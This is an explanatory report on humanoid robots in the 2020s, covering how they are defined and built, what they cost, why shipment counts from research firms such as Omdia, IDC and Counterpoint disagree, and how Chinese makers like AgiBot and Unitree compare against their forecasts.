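# Humanoid and general-purpose robots in the 2020s: how many are built and what they cost

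## What counts as a humanoid robot, and what is inside one

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a human, with a torso, two arms, usually a head, and legs or another base to move it around. University laboratories have made such machines since the 1970s, but companies began to sell them in quantity only in the 2020s. Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou firm that had until then made its money from four-legged robots, sold five humanoids in 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. In 2025 it shipped thousands. Its main Chinese rivals are AgiBot in Shanghai and UBTECH in Shenzhen. The best-known American makers are Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics.

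The case for the human shape is that factories, shops and homes are already designed for human bodies. A robot with the same build could use the same stairs, shelves and tools, and could switch jobs with new software instead of new hardware. Makers call this ability to switch jobs "general-purpose". The number of these robots is one measure of progress, but counts disagree because the people counting differ on which machines qualify and when to start counting them.

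### Which machines count

The International Organization for Standardization defines a humanoid as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human" (ISO, 2021). A draft revision adds a note that moving means both travelling on the lower limbs and handling things with the upper ones (ISO, 2025). Read strictly, this would exclude any robot on wheels. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, uses a looser definition in *Humanoid Robots* (2025). Two legs are typical but not required, and the robot must be able to work in a place designed for people without anyone adapting the place.

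A study group of more than 60 specialists spent over a year on the standards that humanoids need and declined to define the word "humanoid". The group argued in its report, IEEE (2025), that any precise list of features excludes machines that users would want included, while a loose definition includes every robot with a human-like trait. It recommended classifying all robots by what they can do. Oitzman (2025) reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that the classification chapter was among the most heavily debated parts of the document. Humanoids fit awkwardly into R15.08, the existing American standard for industrial mobile robots. A humanoid that walks is classed as a "mobile manipulator", but one that doesn't walk may count as an ordinary industrial robot or fit no category.

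Market researchers, who need new figures every quarter, mostly define a humanoid robot loosely, as one with a torso and two arms on either legs or wheels.

A **full-size humanoid** is about the height of an adult. UBTECH sets the minimum height at 160 cm and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Its Walker S2 is 176 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, according to UBTECH's brochure. Unitree's G1, the most familiar humanoid of the decade, is well below that minimum. It is 132 cm tall, the height of a nine-year-old, and weighs 35 kg.

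A **wheeled humanoid** has a humanoid upper body on a rolling base instead of legs, so it cannot climb stairs but doesn't fall over. One example is the Galbot S1, a two-armed machine for heavy loads in factories and warehouses. Wheeled humanoids are similar to **mobile manipulators**, which ISO defines as a manipulator (a jointed arm) mounted on a mobile platform. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from trucks with a single arm on a wheeled base, is a mobile manipulator that nobody would call a humanoid. If it had a second arm and a head, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was one.

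A **quadruped** walks on four legs and usually has no arms. Unitree's Go2 sells from about $1,600. An **industrial arm**, such as KUKA's KR QUANTEC, is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, generally bolted to a factory floor. Industrial arms are long established and common, with five million at work in the world's factories, according to IFR.

### From target to paid work

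Even after settling which type of robot to count, a company can choose among several accurate figures for how many it has. These figures can be put in order, generally from largest to smallest.

| Claim | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Target | Robots the company intends to make or deliver by some date |
| Capacity | Robots a factory could build in a year if it ran as designed |
| Order | Robots a customer has agreed to take, sometimes over years |
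| Built | Finished robots, including prototypes, test units and unsold stock |
| Shipped | Robots delivered to a customer |
| Installed | Robots set up where the customer will use them |
| Doing paid work | Robots performing a job that somebody would otherwise pay for |

Unitree's 2025 figures show how much a count of humanoids depends on whether it covers robots built, shipped or put to work. In January 2026 the company announced that it had built more than 6,500 humanoids during the year and shipped more than 5,500, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* The research firm Omdia had put its shipments at about 4,200. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, estimate that up to about 250 of the year's robots went into productive pilots or deployments in industry, and most such robots still had a person steering them remotely.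 On these figures, Unitree built at least 26 times as many humanoids as went to work in industry. The 250 is an outside estimate, but even if it is off by a good deal, far fewer robots went to work than were built.

Rankings depend on which machines one counts as well as which rung one uses. Unitree's announcement covered only what it called pure humanoids and urged the industry not to compare them with two-armed robots on wheels. This was fairly clearly aimed at AgiBot, which Omdia had ranked first. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) describes AgiBot's range as including full-size, half-size and wheeled models. Of the first 5,000 robots AgiBot built, 1,412 belonged to its wheeled G series, which leaves about 3,600 others. UBTECH claimed first place in the world with 1,079 sales, which holds if one counts only full-size machines.

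Factory capacity and production targets can be much higher than the number of robots built or delivered. Agility Robotics designed its RoboFab plant in Oregon to make 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put its actual output at between 150 and 500. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series to 5,000, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted roughly a thousand humanoids delivered in the first half of that year. Orders also need careful interpretation. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2s for aircraft assembly, but described the arrangement as an early phase of concept testing, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China.

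Some counts leave out robots that a maker keeps for its own use. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China includes only external sales, not prototypes, trials or internal use, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). Under that rule, Tesla's count would be zero, since it had sold no Optimus robots to outsiders as of June 2026. Omdia, however, includes Tesla among the American firms that each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

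For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports more installations than Omdia reports shipments, even though "installed" should be a stricter standard than "shipped". Different rules about which machines qualify, and different guesses about private companies, affect the totals more than the distinction between installed and shipped does.

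Even a count of robots doing "paid work" depends on which work is included. According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the recording of training data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. A robot rented to dance at a shop opening does earn money, but that isn't evidence that it could replace a warehouse worker, and most questions people ask about humanoids are about warehouse work.

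### Inside one humanoid

The G1 is a useful example because its specifications are public and analysts have estimated the cost of its parts. Unitree lists between 23 and 43 joint motors, depending on the version. According to Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025), the 23-motor version has six in each leg (three at the hip, one at the knee, two at the ankle), five in each arm (three at the shoulder, two at the elbow) and one at the waist. The research version can add 20 more, with two at the waist, two at each wrist and seven in each three-fingered hand.

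A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 powered joints, not counting elaborate fingers. Hands account for much of the difference in joint count between models. The Walker S2 has 52 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), with 11 in each hand and about 30 in the rest of the body. The cheapest G1 has no working hands.

An actuator is the assembly that moves a joint. It usually combines an electric motor, a mechanism that makes the motor's fast, weak spin slower and stronger, sensors, and a circuit that supplies current to the motor. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

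Rotary actuators turn a joint directly, through a gearbox called a reducer. Denain and Rivière distinguish three main kinds. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, suit load-bearing joints such as the thigh. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers use a thin, flexing steel cup to fit a very high gear ratio into a small space, so they are used in wrists and fingers.

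Linear actuators push and pull along a straight line. A motor turns a screw, which drives a nut along its length. The nut moves a rod, and the rod swings the limb like a lever. The screw is often a planetary roller screw, whose threaded rollers spread the load over many points of contact. Tesla uses linear actuators in parts of Optimus, while the G1 works without them.

The rest of the body is closer to consumer electronics. The G1 has a 13-cell lithium battery of 9,000 mAh, or about 420 watt-hours, so the advertised two hours of running time would mean an average draw of around 210 watts. An eight-core processor runs the basic movements, and buyers of the research version can add a stronger computer for AI models. The robot senses its surroundings with a depth camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). The Walker S2 instead uses two ordinary cameras spaced like eyes. It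 makes up for limited battery life by swapping its own battery pack, which UBTECH says takes under three minutes.

### One knee, from current to movement

When the G1 stands up from a crouch, its computer works out how far and how hard the knee should turn and sends that command to the drive circuit. The circuit switches current from the battery through copper coils fixed around the inside of the motor. The coils produce a rotating magnetic field, which pulls around the permanent magnets on the rotor, the part that spins. Within limits, torque, or turning force, rises in proportion to the current.

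The motor alone is too fast and too weak for a leg. Unitree therefore adds a planetary gearbox, which divides the speed and multiplies the torque:

output torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

The base G1's knee can exert up to 90 newton-metres, enough to hold about 9 kg at the end of a metre-long bar. If its gearbox had a ratio of 15 and an efficiency of 95 percent, the motor would have to supply 90 ÷ (15 × 0.95), or about 6.3 newton-metres, and would turn roughly seven times to move the knee through its full 165 degrees. With a strain wave gearbox with a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 87 percent, the motor would have to supply only about 1 newton-metre.

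That difference produces extra heat in the motor. A coil's heat output rises with the square of the current, so the same motor gives off about 36 times as much heat when it produces six times the torque. Unitree reduces the heat with a larger motor, thicker copper windings and smoother magnetic fields. It accepts the rest because low-ratio gearboxes are up to 80 percent cheaper, waste less energy and give way under a knock instead of breaking. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe early G1s that could hold 2 kg at arm's length for a few seconds before they had to cool down. By mid-2026 the G1 could carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes.

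The gearbox's output swings the shin relative to the thigh on a bearing that takes the robot's weight. Sensors called encoders measure the joint's actual angle. The G1 has two per joint, typically one on the motor side and one on the output. The controller compares the reading with the command and corrects the motor current, many hundreds of times a second, until the robot is upright. Some makers also fit a torque sensor, a piece of metal that bends very slightly under load, to measure the force at the joint. With a low gear ratio, the controller can estimate that force from the motor current, so the robot doesn't need a torque sensor.

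A linear knee also multiplies the motor's torque, using a screw and a lever. If the motor applies 2 newton-metres to a screw that advances 5 mm per turn at 85 percent efficiency, the screw pushes with about 2,100 newtons (2π × 2 × 0.85 ÷ 0.005). Acting on a lever 5 cm long, that force produces about 107 newton-metres at the knee.

### Four meanings of what a robot costs

The bill of materials, or BOM, is the total cost of a robot's parts, which Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate at $8,976 for the G1. Unit cost is what the maker spends to produce one finished robot, so it also includes assembly, testing and the cost of units that fail. It is the hardest of these figures to learn from outside the company, and press reports often give the BOM instead. Even Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate their 67 percent gross margin on the G1 by subtracting only the cost of parts from their price of $27,300.

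The selling price also varies. Unitree advertises the G1 from $13,500 before tax and shipping, and in China from 85,000 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. In December 2025, MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 for a research version with working hands. Unitree's revenue from humanoids in 2025 was 868 million yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Divided by 5,500 robots, that is about 158,000 yuan each, or about $23,000. This average mixes several models, but it suggests that few buyers pay the advertised minimum.

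A rental fee covers use of the robot for a set time, and often maintenance and a human operator. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) found that customers' acceptance of leasing and subscriptions had doubled in a year. The fee must cover the robot and its upkeep, which cost about $35,500 under Knuhtsen and colleagues' assumptions for a G1 that moves plastic bins: a two-year life, two shifts a day and a service contract at 15 percent of the price, read here as a yearly charge. Over 8,000 hours of shifts, that is about $4.40 an hour, or nearly $9 per hour of actual work if the robot spends half its time cooling. The remote operator's wage is extra. A low hourly fee may therefore reflect cheap hardware or a low-paid remote operator.

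### Why the numbers matter beyond business

Tesla and Figure AI both plan production lines on which robots do some of the work of building robots. If robots could one day do most of that work, including making the parts and factories, each batch would add to the workforce that builds the next, and output could grow much faster than it could in an industry short of human workers. Denain and Rivière leave this feedback out of their main projections because they expect it to matter only after many capable robots are in use. The feedback would have to start from the robots that exist and the cost of another one. The 250 Unitree humanoids that may have gone to work in 2025 are a better guide to that starting point than the 6,500 that were built.

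## How many humanoids have been shipped

In August 2026, two research firms and a Chinese industry alliance each published a count of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. The highest count was more than 50% above the lowest, even though it covered only Chinese makers. A third research firm published a count in September that fell between those two.

### The rival totals

Of the main counts for 2025, Omdia's (reported by TechNode, 2026) is the lowest and IDC's (reported by CGTN, 2026) is the highest. Counterpoint Research's count (2026) is between them and is the only one based on installations.

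TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 from Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the alliance's claim. Counterpoint Research (2026) published its half-year count in August. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's third-quarter count, published in early December, brought its total for the first nine months to over 38,000 robots.

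| Period | Who counted | Humanoids | From makers other than AgiBot and Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | about 3,600 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | about 16,000 installed | about 6,600 |
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | about 7,300 |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | about 4,800 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 5,300 |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | about 11,400 |
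| First half of 2026 | Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 16,000 | about 7,200 |

The last column is each firm's total minus its own figures for the two largest makers, except that IDC's 2025 row uses Unitree's own announced figure of 5,500.

The three firms' 2025 estimates for AgiBot all fall between 5,100 and 5,200 robots, so AgiBot explains little of the 5,000-robot gap between IDC's and Omdia's totals. Unitree would account for 1,300 of it if IDC accepted the company's own figure of 5,500 while Omdia stayed at 4,200. The other 3,700 or so would then have to come from smaller makers.

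For early 2026, Counterpoint counts about 2,900 more robots than Smart Analytics Global, and about 2,400 of the difference comes from its higher figures for AgiBot and Unitree. Both firms rank the same five companies in the same order and give Unitree 31 percent of the market, according to a Forbes passage that Counterpoint Research reproduces. IDC attributes only about 5,000 robots, or 20 percent, to Unitree, but its total is higher because it counts twice as many robots from all other companies.

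Sources also differ on what "China's share" means. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's figure of over 19,000 robots as the number China shipped. According to Koetsier, Chinese customers bought that 78 percent, while Chinese companies supplied 95 percent of the world total.

### Why the counts differ

Wheeled humanoids explain less of the difference between the four research firms' totals than one might expect, because all four seem to count them. Omdia could hardly have reached 5,168 for AgiBot without them, since 1,412 of the company's first 5,000 robots were wheeled. Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global both rank Galbot, best known for wheeled robots, third in the world. Including wheeled robots matters mainly when comparing these totals with a count of walking robots only. If AgiBot's wheeled share in early 2026 was the same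 as in its first 5,000, removing its wheeled robots and Galbot's would cut Counterpoint's half-year total by roughly a sixth.

Robot size matters more for interpreting the totals. IDC credited AgiBot, the world's largest maker, with 5,200 robots in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size, according to 张 in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. The other three quarters were shorter than most adults, since IDC's full-size class starts at 1.5 metres, 10 cm below UBTECH's threshold.

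IDC's long list of other makers may include sellers of very small, toy-like robots, but its revenue figures suggest that toys made up at most part of the difference between its count and Counterpoint's before the autumn of 2026. IDC put sales in the first half of 2026 at over $740 million, or just under $30,000 per robot. If the 6,000 or so extra robots in IDC's count were toys at $3,000 each, the remaining 19,000 would have had to average about $38,000. That's possible, since full-size and wheeled models cost more, but Unitree's average in 2025 was only about $23,000.

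A third reason is that most makers are private, so researchers depend on company announcements, interviews and estimates. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 robots in 2025, and Counterpoint's estimate of a 27 percent market share works out at about 4,300. Both are well below the 5,500 that Unitree later announced. By June 2026 Fortune was citing Omdia for more than 5,000, so Omdia had apparently revised its estimate. Estimates for Unitree in the first half of 2026 still range from about 5,000 to over 7,000. This range should narrow now that the company is listed in Shanghai and has to publish accounts.

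Companies usually announce how many robots they have built, and they can't have shipped more than that. *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* (Jungco, 2026) reported at the end of June that AgiBot had built its 15,000th robot. Counterpoint's shipment figures for the company add up to about 14,800 from January 2025 to June 2026, which leaves fewer than 200 for prototypes, unsold stock and everything AgiBot delivered before 2025. IDC's figure of 8,600 for the first half of 2026, also given in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), leaves about 1,200, and Smart Analytics Global's 8,400 leaves slightly more. The lower shipment figures look more realistic, at least for AgiBot.

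The difference between shipping and installing a robot matters least here, since Counterpoint found more installations in 2025 than Omdia found shipments.

The alliance's figure of over 30,000 is the hardest to assess. If Chinese companies supplied 95 percent of the world's humanoids, that figure implies a world total of about 32,000, which is 7,000 more than even IDC found. An industry body has a reason to count generously, and its members may report robots built rather than delivered. But the alliance may also know about small makers that foreign researchers miss.

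### PrimeBOT's 10,000 small robots

On 8 November 2026, the Chinese company PrimeBOT announced that it had built its 10,000th "personal robot". Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that the company had announced its 5,000th 14 days earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted about half as many humanoids from all makers worldwide in the first half of 2025.

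PrimeBOT sells two models, the Q1 and the T1, each starting at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). The Q1 is 88 cm tall, has two legs, and can run and jump. It folds up to fit in a backpack, according to KrASIA's *Through Qiyuan, Swancor wants to make personal robots widely affordable*. The T1 is about 60 cm tall and switches between a wheeled-humanoid stance and a four-legged one. Humanoid.Guide's product directory entry, *PrimeBOT T1*, lists the robot's purposes as companionship at home and mobile filming, and gives it a score of zero for handling objects.

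Whether these are humanoids depends on the definition. The Q1 fits ISO's definition fairly well, since it has a body, head and limbs and moves somewhat like a human. It fits the International Federation of Robotics' definition badly, because a robot shorter than a kitchen worktop can't do much in a place designed for adults. Neither model is close to full-size, and the T1 is a humanoid only part of the time. Counterpoint would probably count at least the Q1, because in its January release it discussed Bumi, a robot from the Chinese firm Noetix that costs under $1,600, as a product of the humanoid industry.

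None of the 10,000 can be in the third-quarter count, because PrimeBOT handed over its first robots on 1 October. If other makers ship as many humanoids in the fourth quarter as in the third, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 54,000 without PrimeBOT, or about 64,000 if all 10,000 are delivered and counted. At 5,000 a fortnight, PrimeBOT could build another 19,000 by the end of December, but one fortnight's output during a launch period is weak evidence of how many robots people will buy.

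Sources also disagree about which company the robots should be credited to. *Chinese firm unveils world's smallest humanoid robot* (Ngo, 2026) calls PrimeBOT a subsidiary of AgiBot, while KrASIA describes the robots as a brand of Swancor, whose chief executive used to be a general manager at AgiBot. A researcher who counts the robots as AgiBot's could report that AgiBot tripled its shipments in one quarter.

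It makes sense to leave PrimeBOT out of a count of robot workers, or to list it separately, because ten thousand companion robots that cannot lift a box add nothing to the supply of labour. They do add to demand for small motors and give a factory practice at making legged machines in volume.

### How fast output is growing

Smart Analytics Global's two half-years give the simplest estimate of growth. According to TechNode (2026), makers shipped roughly 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and about 19,100 a year later. If shipments grew at a steady rate in between, their doubling time was:

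12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(19,100 ÷ 5,100) ≈ 6.3 months

Counterpoint's estimate of nearly 300 percent growth over the same period implies a doubling time of about six months, and IDC's estimate of 432 percent implies five. Denain and Rivière estimated that yearly production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025. The earlier trend therefore continued into 2026, within the accuracy of the counts.

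Year-over-year comparisons can hide changes in the growth rate within a year. IDC's totals and growth rates imply that about 4,700 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025, 13,300 in the second half and nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026. The doubling time rose from about four months between the first two periods to between six and seven months between the last two. Counterpoint's half-year figures show no such slowdown, but its figure for the third quarter of 2026 does. Shipments rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026 to 16,000 in the third quarter. The midpoints of those periods are four and a half months apart, so the doubling time was about eight months.

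One quarter is weak evidence, especially when a single company can change the total so much. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts UBTECH's share of third-quarter shipments at 19.8 percent, or nearly 3,200 robots. The company had averaged about 500 a quarter in the first half, so it accounts for roughly half of the world's increase. Most of UBTECH's increase seems to come from a new series of lifelike robots that receive visitors, probably its UWORLD line.

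Denain and Rivière give two reasons to distrust the six-month trend. First, going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are a poor guide to how fast employers would buy robots that could do useful work. A university needs only a few humanoids, and an event company needs only enough for its bookings, so those markets could fill up before the industrial market has properly started.

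The calculation is also sensitive to small errors because the starting number is small. If Smart Analytics Global had missed 1,000 robots in the first half of 2025, a smaller error than Omdia seems to have made about Unitree alone, the doubling time would be 7.3 months instead of 6.3. Over four years, that change would reduce the projected growth from about 200-fold to about 95-fold.

Older kinds of robot offer examples of how humanoid output might grow later. Denain and Rivière estimate that output of quadrupeds was 81,000 in 2025 and doubling every ten months, while output of robotic arms was 570,000 a year and doubling about every eight years. Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable than the humanoid one because customers already pay for quadrupeds to do inspection and security work. But they still take the humanoid trend seriously, because makers have so far had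 little reason to invest in highly automated production lines. If the robots become more useful, that investment could keep output growing quickly.

### What buyers use them for

In Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026, entertainment, research and the recording of training data (which Counterpoint calls "data production") together made up 60 percent or more. Service and guidance took about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent. Applied to 22,000 robots, the last two shares come to about 2,900 robots for manufacturing and 1,100 for warehousing.

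According to Koetsier, IDC found that 69 percent of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent. The remaining 31 percent is close to the 37 percent that Counterpoint gives for service, manufacturing and warehousing combined.

Smart Analytics Global's figures seem to show the reverse, with "industrial and commercial applications" making up more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. TechRepublic presented this as evidence that robots were moving into the workplace, and described manufacturing, logistics and warehousing as the main route to large sales.

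The most likely explanation is that "commercial" covers much of what Counterpoint calls entertainment or data production. A company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer, and so is a firm that buys 50 humanoids to record training data. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehousing shares together fall about 33 points short of 70 percent, and moving half of its largest group into "commercial" would close the gap. Smart Analytics Global lists performance as a separate category when it describes Unitree's customers, which is some evidence against this explanation. But without it, two firms that rank the makers almost identically would disagree completely about where the robots went, and IDC's figures are consistent with Counterpoint's. A figure of 70 percent "industrial and commercial" doesn't mean that 70 percent of the robots are doing industrial work.

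The proportions are different again by revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributes 26 percent of 2025 sales revenue to entertainment and performance, 22 percent to data production, 17 percent to manufacturing, 15 percent to service and guidance, and 6 percent to warehousing. Manufacturing has a larger share of 2025 revenue than of 2026 shipments. Factory robots tend to be bigger and more expensive, which raises their share of revenue relative to their share of units.

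Robots in parks, shops and other public places accounted for the great majority of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots have performed and led educational tours at a Chimelong theme park in southern China since September. The number at Chimelong's parks could approach 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Infox.ru. AgiBot has also supplied the British supermarket chain ASDA with 100 robots that work as shopping guides for more than ten hours a day. Galbot's project with the delivery company Meituan, in which robots work in pharmacies, has moved from a trial to regular operation.

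These are real jobs in that somebody pays for them, and the pharmacy robots plausibly replace some human work. But part of a theme-park robot's value is its novelty, which will fade as robots become familiar.

Factory use is at an earlier stage. AgiBot's G2 checks tablets at the factory's normal pace on a Longcheer Technology production line in Nanchang, according to Gasgoo. But Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, described deployments in industry, warehousing and logistics as still mostly pilot projects, Infox.ru reported in December. The roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 are therefore an upper limit on the number doing routine production work there. In January, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and automotive uses would make up 72 percent of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing together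 accounted for 18 percent of shipments in early 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in about a year to reach that level.

### How the forecasts for 2026 have held up

Most forecasters' initial estimates for 2026 were too low. In April the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese output to grow by 94 percent in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. By July TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) had raised this to 107 percent. Doubling even IDC's high count for 2025 gives about 36,000 robots, and Counterpoint's total had passed that by the end of September. TrendForce also expected AgiBot and Unitree to hold a combined share of nearly 80 percent of shipments. Counterpoint's figures put their share at about 75 percent in the first half and 55 percent in the third quarter.

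In early June, Morgan Stanley's forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026 was around 28,000, Fortune reported. Within a month the bank had raised it to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

The table compares the forecasts with Counterpoint's nine-month total of 38,000. The forecasters use different definitions, so the last column is only a rough guide.

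| Forecast for 2026 | Robots | Needed in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley in June, China | about 28,000 | none |
| Counterpoint in August, world | over 50,000 | about 12,000 |
| Morgan Stanley by July, China | 50,000 | about 13,000 to 20,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global in August, world | about 60,000 | about 22,000 |
| China's own expectation, production | over 100,000 | over 60,000 |

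The number of robots still needed to meet Morgan Stanley's second forecast depends on what "China" means. If it means robots from Chinese makers, about 37,000 had shipped by September, leaving about 13,000 to go. If it means robots sold to Chinese customers, the 78 percent share that IDC found puts the nine-month figure nearer 30,000, leaving about 20,000.

Counterpoint's forecast looks safe, since shipments could fall 25 percent from the third quarter to the fourth and still reach it. To reach Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000, shipments would have to rise nearly 40 percent in one quarter. That is somewhat faster than the recent pace, but PrimeBOT could make up the difference if Smart Analytics Global decides to count it. Smart Analytics Global also counted fewer shipments in the first half than Counterpoint did, so by its own figures the second half would have to bring about 41,000,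 more than twice the first-half total.

The expectation of over 100,000 that Zhang reports is for robots produced rather than shipped, so it can include unsold stock and robots that makers keep. Even so, meeting it would mean producing more robots in three months than the world shipped in the previous nine. China seems unlikely to reach that number without a very broad definition of humanoid and many small robots.

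### Forecasts for 2030

Published forecasts for 2030 start at 500,000 robots a year, from Smart Analytics Global. In April 2026, IDC forecast more than 510,000, and in September it raised this to more than 750,000. Fortune reported that Omdia expects shipments of advanced robots to pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

All of these forecasts assume that growth will slow considerably. To go from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, shipments would have to double about every 16 months. If they kept doubling every six months, they would reach about 15 million by 2030. Smart Analytics Global is cautious partly because it doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years, so its forecast of 500,000 depends mostly on workplaces. TechRepublic adds that Chinese makers could find it harder to expand in the United States, because new American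 restrictions generally prevent new foreign-made advanced robots from getting the radio authorisation they need to be sold there.

Denain and Rivière instead estimate how many humanoids the world could make if the robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Their lowest figure is three times Smart Analytics Global's forecast, mainly because they assume almost unlimited demand, while the forecast depends on what customers will want to buy.

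## Chinese makers

The Chinese companies AgiBot, Unitree, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju together shipped 86 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Unitree mostly sells small walking robots to laboratories and schools, UBTECH sells adult-sized ones to factories, and Galbot is best known for wheeled robots in shops and pharmacies. AgiBot sells both walking and wheeled robots to almost every kind of customer.

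The 2026 shipments in the table come from Counterpoint. The third-quarter figures are Counterpoint's market shares, as quoted in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), multiplied by a world total of 16,000. The 2025 column mixes company figures with outside estimates.

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
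| AgiBot | about 5,200 | 9,700 | about 4,600 | 40,000 to 50,000, types unstated |
| Unitree | 5,215 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 | – |
| UBTECH | 1,079, full-size only | about 1,000 | about 3,200 | 5,000, Walker S series only |
| Galbot | over 1,000 | over 1,100 | about 800 | – |
| Leju | between 150 and over 2,000 | 650 | under 800 | – |
| Booster | over 1,000 | under 650 | about 850 | – |

### AgiBot

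AgiBot started in early 2023 and makes three lines of humanoid. The A series is full-size and the X series is about half-size, and both walk. The G series rolls on wheels. The company finished building its first 5,000 robots in late 2025. According to Gasgoo, 1,846 were from the X series, 1,742 from the A series and 1,412 from the G series. The roughly 3,900 AgiBot robots that IDC did not class as full-size in 2025 therefore probably include the G series as well as the X series.

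The X2 sells widely to Chinese firms that rent out robots for events, and it also works as a shop guide. 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026) names the customer for 100 of these guides as 爱仕达 (Aishida), a Chinese cookware brand. Gasgoo named the customer as ASDA, the British supermarket chain, but this seems to be a mistranslation. At the Chimelong theme park, AgiBot's robots run for eight hours a day at more than 100 spots.

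AgiBot mostly supplies factories with its wheeled G2. According to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), eight AgiBot robots ran around the clock for six days in June 2026 on Longcheer's tablet line, where they loaded, unloaded and moved tablets. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and copies of it took one to two weeks. The shorter setup time matters more for future sales than the test itself, because a robot that needs four months of engineering at every new post would be hard to sell in large numbers. However, the figures come from AgiBot and cover only copies of one task within one project.

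According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an AgiBot executive said at a conference in Lisbon that the company had sold more than 20,000 robots and had more than 1,000 working in Chinese factories. If both numbers are right, about one in 20 of its robots works in a Chinese factory.

### AgiBot's target of 40,000 to 50,000

In July 2026 Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at AgiBot, said the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots that year. According to Counterpoint, it shipped 9,700 in the first half. Its 28.8 percent share of third-quarter shipments comes to about 4,600 more, for a nine-month total of about 14,300. To reach even 40,000, AgiBot would have to ship nearly 26,000 in the fourth quarter, more than five times as many as in the third.

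The 28.8 percent figure is second-hand, but AgiBot's own production figures support it. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the company had built 15,000 humanoids by the end of June and 20,000 by September, so it built about 5,000 in the third quarter. Counterpoint is also unlikely to have missed many AgiBot humanoids, because the company had built only about 5,000 by the end of 2025 and so can't have shipped many more than 15,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

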